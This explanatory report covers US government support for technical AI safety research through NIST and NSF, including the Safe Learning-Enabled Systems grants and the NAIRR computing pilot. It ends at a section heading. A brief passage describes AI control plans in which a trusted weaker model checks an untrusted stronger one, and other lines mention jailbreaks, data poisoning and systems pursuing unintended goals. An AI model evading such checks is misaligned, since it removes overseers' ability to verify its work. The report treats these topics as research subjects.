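# Government research institutions such as NIST and NSF as venues for technical AI safety research

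## What standards bodies, science funders and regulators do

Technical AI safety research is work on understanding how AI systems behave and making them do what people intend, and its strands overlap. Interpretability research explains a model's behavior, often by examining its internal workings. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or how it behaves. Robustness research aims to keep a system working when its inputs are strange or someone tries to break it. Alignment research aims to make a model's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend.

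Much technical AI safety research happens inside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Governments also support it. The United States does so largely through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation (NSF), neither of which writes binding rules for AI companies. Both agencies are far older than the AI industry, and their earlier purposes still shape what they can do about AI.

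### NIST, NSF and the powers they lack

NIST is a standards body that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. Congress founded it in 1901 because American industry had what NIST (2009) called a "second-rate measurement infrastructure" that lagged behind those of the United Kingdom and Germany. It was called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988 and is now part of the Department of Commerce. Its own scientists work on subjects including atomic clocks, nanomaterials and computer chips. NIST (2001) described itself as a "non-regulatory agency", and IEEE's *NIST*, an engineering society's profile, explains that the agency does not regulate industries or enforce mandatory standards. A company can ignore NIST's guidance without penalty unless someone else makes it binding, as when a regulator cites it in a rule or a customer writes it into a contract.

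Since 2023 NIST has also housed a unit that tests advanced AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI.

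NSF funds outside researchers, whom it usually chooses by expert review. Congress created it in 1950 as an independent agency, outside any department. Harris (2021), in *The National Science Foundation*, an overview for Congress, notes that NSF does no research in-house and is the largest federal source of money for basic research in computer science and mathematics. NSF first checks that a proposal is complete. Outside experts then judge its intellectual merit and broader impacts, an NSF program officer makes a recommendation, and a division director usually decides, subject to a final financial review. In fiscal year 2020, NSF funded about 28% of competitively reviewed proposals. Some program officers are "rotators", scientists on loan from universities for up to four years. They bring current knowledge of their fields, but most come from institutions that receive NSF grants, which raises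 the risk of conflicts of interest.

A regulator can make or enforce binding rules and punish those who break them. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must approve a new drug before a company may sell it in the country. It requires trial data for that approval and can inspect the company's factories, so its staff includes inspectors and lawyers as well as scientists. NIST has no comparable power over AI developers, which can decline a test or stop cooperating. NSF can attach conditions to its funding, but they bind only those who accept it.

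Because these agencies cannot compel companies to cooperate, a developer may show a standards body a weakness that it would keep from an investigator. But the agency depends on the company's goodwill, and it may describe its role in terms a regulator would not use. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, and lists among its tasks opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

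These institutions also judge success differently. A drug regulator succeeds if it keeps dangerous products off the market and lets useful ones reach it. NIST, whose mission is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness, succeeds if others adopt its measurements and standards. NSF succeeds if the work it funds leads to discoveries and trains scientists, though the value of these results often takes years to become clear.

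### How public money and help reach researchers

Federal agencies can support research through several legal forms, and the form they choose determines who sets the research question, who does the work and who sees the results.

| Form | How it works | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | The agency pays an outside team for a project that the team proposed, and mostly leaves it alone | NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards to university teams |
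| Cooperative agreement | Like a grant, but agency staff take a substantial part in the work | NSF's support for the 1990s Stanford digital library project in which Google's search engine began |
| Contract | The agency buys a defined product or service for its own use | NSF's purchase of logistics for its Antarctic stations |
| Cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) | A federal laboratory and an outside party share staff, equipment or data; no federal money goes to the outside party | The agreements that companies and universities signed to join NIST's AI consortium |
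| Prize or open competition | The agency publishes a goal and pays whoever meets it best | The $2 million that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid in 2005 for the fastest driverless car over a desert course |
| Shared facility | The government pays for equipment that outside researchers apply to use | The NIST Center for Neutron Research |
| In-house laboratory | Government employees do the research | NIST's Information Technology Laboratory |

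The Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 sets out when agencies use contracts, grants and cooperative agreements. An agency must use a contract when it is mainly buying something for the government. When it is mainly supporting a public purpose, it uses a grant, or a cooperative agreement if it expects to be substantially involved. According to Harris, NSF distributed 74% of its research and education money in fiscal year 2020 through grants, 21% through cooperative agreements and 5% through contracts.

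Research by an agency's own staff is called intramural, and research it pays others to do is called extramural. NSF's research is almost wholly extramural, while NIST has large laboratories of its own. A grant for AI safety research gives a professor money and freedom but no right to look inside a company's model. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) can give a government scientist closer access to a company's technology, but the company has to agree to the terms, and federal law allows the laboratory to withhold the results from the public for up to five years.

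### How AI became part of their work

NSF has funded AI research since the early 1960s and now spends over $700 million a year on it, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*. Safety is a small part of that spending. Specific legal duties came later, with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, part of a defense bill that became law on January 1, 2021. The Act added a section to NIST's governing law and amended NSF's, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The NIST section called for voluntary standards and a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

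President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, directed NIST to write guidelines for testing generative AI and NSF to start a pilot of shared computing for researchers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Many of the resulting programs and institutions continued, though often with new names and purposes.

The current assignments come from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan*, a law firm's note, calls its policy goals nonbinding, and it carries no budget, which only Congress can provide. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), nevertheless gives the agencies a good deal to do:

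- NIST is to lead work on the science of measuring AI, together with the Energy Department and NSF, and to publish guidelines that help federal agencies run their own evaluations. It is also to strike references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary framework that followed from the 2020 Act.
- The NIST center is to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare evaluation methods, help developers protect their models from theft and sabotage, and test Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.
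- NSF is to widen researchers' access to computing, models and data through the shared computing pilot, and to invest with the Energy Department in secure sites for trying out AI systems.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, is to lead a program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness in collaboration with NSF and the NIST center. (Control here means keeping an AI system within set limits; adversarial robustness means resistance to deliberate attack.)

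The program on that last line is the plan's most direct commitment to technical safety research. The White House argued that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model hard to trust in defense and other work where lives are at stake. AI Forge, a joint program of defense, science and standards agencies, has since begun funding universities.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The text, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* reprinted in full, exempts statutes and does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants. It defines SI as the technologies already covered by the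 legal definition of artificial intelligence, namely machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so even a spam filter can count. AI researchers, by contrast, use "superintelligence", usually one word, to mean a still hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new definition for Congress to enact.

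Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that several departments now use both "superintelligence" (SI) and "artificial intelligence". At the Energy Department, half of the 12 project descriptions in an announcement about "Super Intelligence" contain "AI". On NSF's website, the link for finding SI funding runs a search for "artificial intelligence". California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence".

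### Whether governments should pay for this research

The usual economic argument for public research money goes back to papers by Richard Nelson in 1959 and Kenneth Arrow in 1962. Because knowledge costs much less to copy than to produce, a firm that pays for a discovery collects only part of its value. Suppose a method for catching deceptive behavior in AI models would cost $10 million to develop and would save five developers $4 million each, or $20 million in total. If one firm pays for the method and the other four can read about it and copy it, the first firm loses $6 million, so it has no reason to begin. A government can pay the $10 million and let everyone use the result. Secrecy or a patent might let the firm keep more of the value, but would leave the public exposed to rivals' models that lack the method.

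Companies would fund a good deal of alignment and evaluation research without public money, because they need models that follow instructions in order to sell them. Public money adds most to AI safety research when the benefits go mainly to a company's competitors or to third parties, as with common test methods or studies likely to reveal problems with a product.

Unfavorable findings also carry more weight when they come from an outsider, because a developer that tests its own model has a commercial stake in the result. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has argued for federal research agreements with AI companies and interpretability organizations, partly to probe critical systems for weaknesses. Government evaluators can have interests of their own, however. The NIST center evaluates both American and Chinese models, and its official tasks include helping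 to ensure American dominance of international standards. Its findings about a Chinese model deserve the same scrutiny as a company's findings about its own models.

Two barriers are limited access to the most important models and the cost of computing. Rigorous experiments often need a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and its training data, which developers of closed models keep to themselves. Large amounts of computing often come only with long-term contracts, which the Action Plan, in AGORA's copy, describes as "far beyond the budgetary reach of most academics". A grant of ordinary size does not cover that cost, and some findings about small models may not hold for large ones.

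Public procedures are also slow. NSF aims to answer applicants within about six months, and by then a developer may have replaced the model under study. Expert review takes time but improves quality and fairness, so the delay is more reasonable for basic science than for testing a product. Staff cuts have added to the problem. According to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026), NSF lost 18.3% of its workforce between September 2024 and October 2025, and its chief management officer called the remaining staff of about 1,300 "too low".

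Pay is a related problem, since leading AI companies offer researchers far more than federal pay scales allow. NSF can partly avoid these limits because some of its rotators stay on their universities' payrolls, where the limits do not apply. Harris notes that these rotators generally cost more than federal employees, and that in 2017 Congress ordered NSF to justify annually each of their salaries above the federal maximum.

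The strongest support for the objection about political control comes from events since 2025. NSF's founders tried to insulate it from such control by giving six-year terms to its director and to members of the National Science Board, which sets its policies. Elected officials answer for how agencies spend public money, so there is a fair argument against too much insulation. But the six-year terms did not stop the White House from dismissing all 22 sitting board members by email in April 2026, according to NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack on research* (2026). The White House cited a Supreme Court ruling that raised doubts about the powers of officials whom the Senate has not confirmed. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, found this explanation puzzling because removing the members would not fix the problem even if the ruling applied.

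Individual awards have come under pressure too. Federal records show that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, had a role in starting the termination of NSF grants (FedScoop, *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*, 2026). The records also indicate that the White House flagged awards to cut. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told a House committee in July that the White House "is not involved in which proposals get funding" (FedScoop, *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions*). The records do not refute him, because they concern ending old grants and he was talking about choosing new ones. In May the White House budget office had proposed letting political appointees approve grants across the government. *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules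 to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) reports that NSF planned to follow the proposal early but backed off in November.

Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the congressional committees that set the agency's budget never stopped defending it, even as its standing in the executive branch collapsed. But NSF will probably make about 6,100 new awards in fiscal year 2026, 46% below the 2021 to 2024 average and the fewest in over 40 years, according to a *Nature* analysis relayed by 文 (2026) in *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*. Part of the drop comes from NSF now paying for most multiyear awards up front, so the same money covers fewer of them. The main cause was that $1 billion of NSF's $8.8 billion budget went into a central account that its core programs could not use. An NSF employee who asked not to be named said that most of the $1 billion was going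 to a program of "major research challenges" in fields such as advanced materials and AI. AI research may well gain from the White House's priorities, but professors with unfashionable questions about AI safety have fewer open programs to apply to.

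## NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants, 2023 to 2024

In February 2023 NSF opened a grant program devoted to AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. A learning-enabled system is any system that uses machine learning, such as a self-driving car, a power grid controller or a chatbot. Two private donors joined NSF in the program, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The announcement followed about a year of negotiation, so planning began well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

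### What NSF asked for

NSF set the program's terms in its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (solicitation 23-562). It planned to spend $10 million in each of fiscal years 2023 and 2024, on about nine awards a year. Teams could apply for a Foundation project, with up to $800,000 over three years, or a Synergy project, with up to $1.5 million over four. NSF expected to fund at most five Foundation and four Synergy projects per deadline. Only US universities and nonprofit organizations could apply. A researcher could join only one proposal per deadline and could lead or work on no more than two awards over the life of the program.

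Researchers usually test a machine learning model on a fixed set of examples. NSF considered this weak evidence for a system in a high-stakes setting, because the system may meet conditions that no example covered. It also accepted that proving a system safe for every possible input may be impossible. As a compromise, it settled on guarantees that hold for data generated systematically from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" operating environments, plus monitoring for anything unexpected after deployment.

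Parts of the solicitation come close to the concerns of alignment researchers. NSF listed several failures that developers must prevent, including "competently achieving unintended objectives", meaning that a system skillfully pursues the wrong goal. It also noted that researchers might in some cases need to reverse-engineer a model's internal logic, which is essentially interpretability research.

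Every proposal needed four labeled parts, and NSF returned without review any proposal that lacked one. Take an imaginary warehouse robot that uses a neural network to recognize people:

- Components: the team describes the parts of the system and explains why they suit it. Here these would be the recognition network and the software that steers the robot.
- Rationale: the team states in plain language what "safe" means for the whole system, in terms precise enough to measure, and why it matters. For instance, the moving robot might have to stay half a meter from any person, with less than one failure per million hours.
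- Safety plan: the team lists the conditions under which the guarantee holds, such as normal lighting and people who walk and do not run. It also proposes an automated, or at least partly automated, way to check how far the system meets the guarantee.
- Validation: the team explains how it will test that method through simulation, prototypes and real systems, which can be small-scale. A Synergy project had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

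NSF also ruled out several kinds of work, including projects that applied existing methods without attention to safety and projects in which safety was mainly a by-product of better ordinary performance. For example, raising an image recognizer's accuracy from 95% to 97% would make dangerous mistakes rarer, but it would not improve the recognizer's ability to detect inputs it can't handle reliably. Companies already have strong reasons to pay for accuracy. Safety research that might also make AI more capable could still qualify, such as a tool for inspecting a model's internal workings that developers might later use to build a stronger model.

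The program also excluded research on securing systems against attackers. Safety and security are easier to separate for a warehouse robot than for a chatbot, because users deliberately cause many of a chatbot's worst failures. By February 2025 the program's own researchers no longer separated the two. That month they met with invited outsiders at the University of Pennsylvania, where one of the day's four working groups dealt entirely with attacks and defenses. *Science of Safe AI*, the report of that meeting (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), discusses jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data as safety problems like any other.

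### How NSF chose the projects

NSF used its standard merit review, with some additions for this program. After staff confirmed that a proposal contained the four required parts, a program officer picked reviewers, usually three to ten experts from outside the agency. Applicants could suggest reviewers or ask to avoid certain people, and staff screened the reviewers for conflicts of interest. The reviewers, working alone or as a panel, applied the two usual criteria, intellectual merit and broader impacts, and a proposal had to do well on both. They also judged the quality of the four required parts. The program officer then made a recommendation to a division director. After the director acted on it, a grants officer checked the budget and legal terms, and only this officer could commit NSF's money.

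Applicants receive the full reviews without the reviewers' names. NSF's 2023 examples of broader impacts included national security, economic competitiveness, and fuller participation of women and underrepresented groups in science, so a project on drone safety could show broader impacts in several ways.

Applications for the first round closed on May 26, 2023, and Arizona State University's share of one project began about four months later, on October 1, according to ASU's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems*. Applications for the second round closed on January 16, 2024, and at least two of its projects began that October, more than eight months later. NSF's six-month target covers only the steps up to the director's decision, so this gap does not show that NSF missed it.

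Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the program, equal to a quarter of the planned $20 million, as part of its work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". In return, the two donors could watch the review and see the proposals, panel summaries and anonymized reviews, and they receive each project's annual and final reports. NSF ran the review and made every award decision. It also barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or writers of support letters.

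This arrangement protects applicants from a donor's preferences. It also means that the risks of advanced AI, Open Philanthropy's reason for giving, never became a criterion for choosing projects. A donor in that position can influence a program only when it negotiates the text of the solicitation with the agency.

### What the money paid for

By December 2023, the University of Pennsylvania had won two "inaugural" grants, one Foundation and one Synergy, as Mallon (2023) reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. NSF announced the awards nationally in June 2024, naming 11 projects with a total of $10.9 million, an average of just under $1 million each.

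| Subject | Universities | Aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots and vehicles | Princeton | A supervisor that watches a robot's or car's actions and steps in when needed |
| Robots and vehicles | Illinois Urbana-Champaign, South Carolina | Autonomous systems that adapt safely to unexpected changes and obstacles |
| Robots and vehicles | Virginia | Rare but realistic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, so that engineers can fix it |
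| Autonomous systems in general | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | A principled trade-off between the risk of exploring an unknown environment and the value of what a system learns there |
| Autonomous systems in general | Nebraska–Lincoln, Augusta | Ways to assess and verify the safety of a whole system |
| Reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Safety guarantees for systems that learn by trial and reward |
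| Reinforcement learning | Pennsylvania | The same, for systems that rely on cameras and other sensors |
| Power systems | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Learning-enabled power systems that withstand rare events |
| Machine learning in general | Wisconsin–Madison | Algorithms that detect inputs unlike their training data |
| Generative models | Harvard | Checks and fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT, with mathematical assurances |
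| Generative models | UCLA, Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Algorithms that assess and enforce safety limits on AI that generates sequences |

Eight of the 11 projects concern machines, power systems or reinforcement learning, and two concern generative models. None of the summaries mentions interpreting a model's internal workings, although the solicitation invited such work.

Some of the robot research resembles work on language models. The Illinois and South Carolina team builds on an older engineering design called Simplex. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a design in which a high-performance learned controller runs the vehicle in normal conditions, and a simpler controller that engineers trust takes over when the vehicle is about to cross a safety boundary. Researchers on AI control have a similar plan for language models, in which a weaker model that they trust checks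 or replaces the work of a stronger one that they do not. The safety boundary is harder to define for language models. An engineer can define a car's safe region by its position and speed, but nobody has a comparable measure of when an email or a thousand lines of code is about to become unsafe.

The grants were modest. Arizona State's share of its project is $750,000 over four years, or less than $190,000 a year, and universities typically take a good part of such money for overhead. The rest pays for a few people and ordinary equipment.

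Awards from the second deadline began in the autumn of 2024, including one that deals directly with language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois received $800,000 for it. They noted that developers often rely on people to label a model's outputs as safe or unsafe, which is slow and varies between labelers. Zhao and Zhang proposed measures that a computer can calculate from the outputs alone, using optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that measures how much it would take to turn one distribution into another. A computer could estimate how far to trust a model's answer, for instance, by comparing it with documents from the internet. They divided safety into three parts: a model should recognize unusual situations, give consistent answers to similar questions, and serve the user's aims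 without false or misleading information.

To fix the problems they find, Zhao and Zhang can retrain models with public weights to make unsafe answers less likely. With closed models, they can only prompt repeatedly for a better answer, because the NSF grant does not give them access to a company's weights.

The other known awards from this round are closer to the first. Tianyi Zhang's project at Purdue tests and repairs the software of self-driving vehicles in near-collisions (CPS-VO, *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles*). Kyriakos Vamvoudakis of Georgia Tech is combining two kinds of learning, one that builds an explicit model of its environment and one that does not (CPS-VO, *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*). Georgia Tech's part is worth $400,000, and both projects run to September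 2027. Another Illinois team, under Hanghang Tong and Jingrui He, received $800,000 for work on graph neural networks, which learn from data about connections, such as payments between bank accounts. These models can become outdated. For example, fraudsters change their habits to escape detection, so a model trained on last year's fraud may miss this year's. *Illinois team receives NSF grant for safe graph neural networks* (Adams, 2024) attributes the money to an "NSF AI-Safety program", which is almost certainly this one, since Tong attended the program's 2025 meeting.

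### Results so far

The Nebraska and Augusta project shows most clearly what a grant of this kind produces in roughly its first year. The project is about verification, the attempt to prove what a neural network can and cannot do across a whole range of inputs. Verification becomes much harder as networks grow, and *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* (Xiang, 2025) describes two ways the Augusta researcher, Weiming Xiang, tried to make networks easier to verify.

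One method splits a task among several small networks. Xiang tested it on a dataset of handwriting motions, for which a single network had 200 hidden neurons. He divided the space of possible positions into regions and gave each region its own network of 20 neurons, with rules for passing from one to the next. He then calculated the reachable set, meaning every position the system could get to. On five shapes, the calculation took between 0.08% and 3.6% of the time needed for the single network, and the resulting bounds were tighter. On a separate benchmark, predicting the movements of an industrial robot with six joints, the split design also had the best accuracy of the methods compared.

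The other approach deals with compression. Engineers often shrink a network so that it fits on a small device, for instance by deleting connections or rounding numbers, and the smaller network may not keep the safety properties of the original. Xiang measures the greatest possible difference between the two:

ρ = max ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖, over all inputs x in a set X

Here f₁ is the original network, f₂ is the compressed one, and X contains every input the system might receive, usually infinitely many. A test on a thousand images gives only the largest difference among those images, but verification methods can put a limit on ρ for all of X. If a proof shows that the original's outputs always stay at least a distance m from anything unsafe, and ρ is smaller than m, the compressed network is safe too. When ρ is too large, further training of the compressed network can reduce it. Xiang tried this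 with eight standard compression methods on two image-recognition networks.

These advances for controllers and small image models are a long way from working for chatbots, whose networks have billions of parameters and whose unsafe outputs can't be defined by a simple distance measure. Alur and colleagues write that formal verification "suffers from serious scalability challenges" and struggles with properties that depend on meaning, and that strong mathematical bounds are difficult to achieve for large language models in practice. They add that statistical guarantees scale better but may miss rare events and often fail when conditions change.

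NSF's test of success was whether developers of future systems could explain informally why a system is safe to deploy in unpredictable environments, and back the explanation with rigorous evidence. In 2025 Alur and colleagues still found that the best models lacked adequate safety guarantees, but no one could expect a $20 million program to change that in 18 months. Formal accounts of what the projects achieved are also still to come, since each team has until 120 days after its grant ends to give NSF a final report and a public summary. These are due in late January 2027 for three-year projects that began in October 2023, and in early 2028 for projects that end in September 2027.

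The closest thing to a public assessment is the report on the 2025 meeting. Its value as evidence is limited because grant holders and other academics wrote it, with NSF staff among the participants. They concluded that safety is "a particularly worthwhile focus for academic research funded by government agencies". People who depend on grants can be expected to reach that conclusion, but they give a good reason for it, which is that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to make money from. The report is more convincing on what the field lacks. It contains no agreed definition of safety, lists many missing benchmarks, and says that interpretability research sometimes stops at toy examples.

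### Did peer review favor established fields?

A common objection to funding AI safety through an agency like NSF is that its reviewers are established scientists who favor the kinds of work they know how to judge, so money meant for a new problem goes to old fields under a new name. The first round of grants fits this description. According to Alur and colleagues, most of the program's researchers come from control theory (the mathematics of steering machines), formal methods (mathematical proof about software), or the study of cyber-physical systems, in which computers run physical equipment. All three fields worked on safety long before modern AI. NSF's general review questions may add to the effect, since two of the five concern the team's qualifications and resources, and a team new to a subject will tend to score lower on both.

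The reviewers could choose only among the proposals they received, and the solicitation strongly influenced what those were. A control theorist can easily state a precise safety property for a whole system, list the assumptions behind it and test it on a small vehicle. In early 2023 almost nobody could do that for a language model. The timetable also favored teams that already had ideas, because NSF published the call in late February and closed it in late May, when ChatGPT had been public for less than six months.

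The rejected proposals would help settle the question. If NSF rejected many strong proposals about language models, the reviewers were at fault. If it received few, the problem was the solicitation or the state of the field. Hardly anyone outside the agency can check, because NSF keeps reviews confidential. But Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had access to the proposals and reviews, and a public analysis from them would be more useful than further argument.

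Defenders of the program can reply that its purpose was to attract established researchers. NSF wanted to create a community of people who both design learning-enabled systems and reason rigorously about their safety, and none existed to fund. Some of the evidence supports them. Tianyi Zhang came from research on programming tools, and Tong and He came from graph learning. The 2025 meeting was also the annual gathering of the program's grant holders. One aim given in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* was to "broaden the scope" of the program, so the organizers invited specialists in machine learning theory and natural language processing. The teams at Illinois planned to add their findings to at least seven existing courses, and Zhao and Zhang hoped to start a new graduate course.

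The label "new" fits other recipients poorly. Vamvoudakis already specialized in safe autonomy, and Xiang's project belongs to an established line of work on verifying neural networks, so the grants mostly paid for more of what they were already doing. That can still be worthwhile, and their habit of writing down every assumption behind a safety claim would improve much of the research on language models. But for its size, the program did little to get more people working on advanced AI. Two of 11 projects did so in the first round, and at least one did in the second. A funder that wants work on a specific problem has to write that problem into the call for proposals. AI Forge, which came later, does this more.

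### After the second round

NSF issued no third call for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* proposals, and the program's web page is now marked "Archived". Existing grants continue, and Arizona State lists its own as active. Sethuraman Panchanathan, the NSF director who announced the awards, resigned in April 2025 as the administration began to cut the agency's staff and grants.

NSF spent about $636 million on AI in fiscal year 2024, according to the *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* chapter of its 2026 budget request. The $10 million a year planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems equaled 1.6% of that. For 2026 the administration requested $655 million for AI while proposing to cut NSF's total budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the overall cut.

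The administration's request would also have shifted AI money away from the part of NSF that studies AI itself and toward using AI in other sciences. AI funding for the computing directorate, which ran the safety program, would have fallen by 17%, from $342 million to $285 million. AI funding for biology would have risen from $20 million to $50 million, and for the geosciences from $2 million to $24 million. These are requested amounts, not what Congress enacted, and they overlap with other budget lines.

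NSF still plans to support safety research. The same document lists the "explainability and robustness of AI-based decision-making" among the subjects that NSF will fund. Researchers now have to compete for that money within broader programs, against proposals that have nothing to do with safety. Xiaolong Ma of the University of Arizona won $500,000 over five years to develop safety protocols for generative models, through NSF's CAREER program for young faculty. AI Analytics' *Safety, Human-(mis)alignment, and Interaction-awareness in Control*, which republishes award data, lists a CAREER grant of the same size to Yorie Nakahira of Carnegie Mellon University, from July 2025. Also according to AI Analytics, a $600,000 grant to the University of Colorado Boulder for verifying systems such as vehicles and medical devices began in June 2026. It came from the cyber-physical systems program, which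 suits much of the work that Safe Learning-Enabled Systems had funded.

These grants are about the size of the smaller ones under the old program, but they no longer come with a common deadline, a requirement to state and test a safety guarantee, or an annual meeting where grant holders compare methods. A professor with a good idea can still get money, but NSF no longer asks the whole field for proposals.

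It is uncertain whether private donors would pay for another attempt. In September 2025, leaders from 27 philanthropic organizations met NSF staff in Washington. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*, they valued NSF's peer review, data standards and reach, but worried that federal funding could not be guaranteed from one budget to the next, which makes it hard for a foundation's board to commit. Foundations also tend to measure results over two or three years, while NSF's investments can take a decade or more to produce them. Many of the ideas at the meeting were for shared platforms for data, trials or evaluation, rather than separate research projects like those Open Philanthropy's $5 million had helped fund.

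NSF's recent partnerships follow that preference. NSF and the chipmaker Nvidia are paying for fully open AI models for science, which outside researchers can examine more fully than closed ones. According to *Astera Partnering with the National Science Foundation to Support Open Science* (Moss, 2026), NSF announced $380 million in July 2026 for a network of automated laboratories, and the Astera Institute, a private research organization, promised up to $20 million more to help the laboratories share their data and methods openly.

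## Shared computing and model access for academic researchers

An $800,000 grant supports a lot of research on robot controllers, but research on large language models also requires access to the models and the hardware to run them. Interpretability researchers need a model's weights and control over the machine that runs it so they can read or change its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt. A commercial service such as ChatGPT returns only the final output.

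Model size is a further obstacle. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, so a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI). *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit for a well-equipped lab at about 70 billion weights. In the paper's example, a model with 530 billion weights needs a terabyte of GPU memory. A researcher would need more than a dozen top-end GPUs in several linked machines, and would have to write code that divides the model among them.

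A survey of 184 interpretability papers recorded how well the largest open model in each paper scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25%. Among papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open models existed. The survey suggests that cost and engineering may be part of the reason, but it doesn't show how much they matter, because some researchers choose small models that are easier to analyze completely. Much of what the field had published about model internals by 2024 came from systems far weaker than the ones people were using.

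### The National AI Research Resource

Congress asked for a plan for shared AI computing in the 2020 Act that gave NIST its AI duties. A task force worked on the plan from 2021 to 2023, and in January 2024 NSF launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot. NAIRR mostly combines products donated by companies with time on supercomputers that federal agencies already support, and allocates both to researchers in the United States.

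The pilot depends on donations from companies. NSF lists $30 million from Nvidia, of which $24 million is computing on Nvidia's own cloud, and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. In about mid-2025 UIDP, an association of universities and companies, put NSF's investment at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions at $80 million a year. By September 2025 the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were all "on pause", according to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a guide for applicants.

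To apply, a researcher writes a proposal of at most three pages. The project must involve AI, the team must work through an eligible organization in the United States, and the results must be open. Each month, at least two reviewers assess each proposal on whether the team is ready to start, whether it needs the resource, and whether its estimate of computing time is sound. Michael and Middelkoop advise applicants to show how they calculated that estimate. A committee with members from every provider matches successful proposals to machines, sometimes granting less time than the team requested. Applicants hear within three months, get access one to three weeks later, and have up to a year to finish. For a small trial on one machine, they can file a start-up request and get an answer within two weeks.

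That is quicker than a grant, but the machines are modest by industry standards. The federally supported systems on Michael and Middelkoop's list had about 1,360 Nvidia H100-generation GPUs, which researchers from every field share. Meta used more than 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open model. A university can't train a frontier model on NAIRR, but it can study a finished one, which takes far less computing.

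According to NSF, by September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects and had more than 25 private partners. That month NSF announced an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. Bruch (2026) reported in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center under a five-year, $35 million cooperative agreement. The two institutions will coordinate the providers, build a single national portal, and train and support users.

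The $7 million-a-year award covers organization and services, so new processors have to come from elsewhere. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million program for state and regional computing hubs. It also put $20 million into Nexus, a Georgia Tech supercomputer that will support NAIRR, with at least 90% of its capacity reserved for researchers across the country, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*. NAIRR still has no permanent legal status. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill earlier in 2026 that would grant it that status, MeriTalk reported.

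### How much of NAIRR goes to safety research

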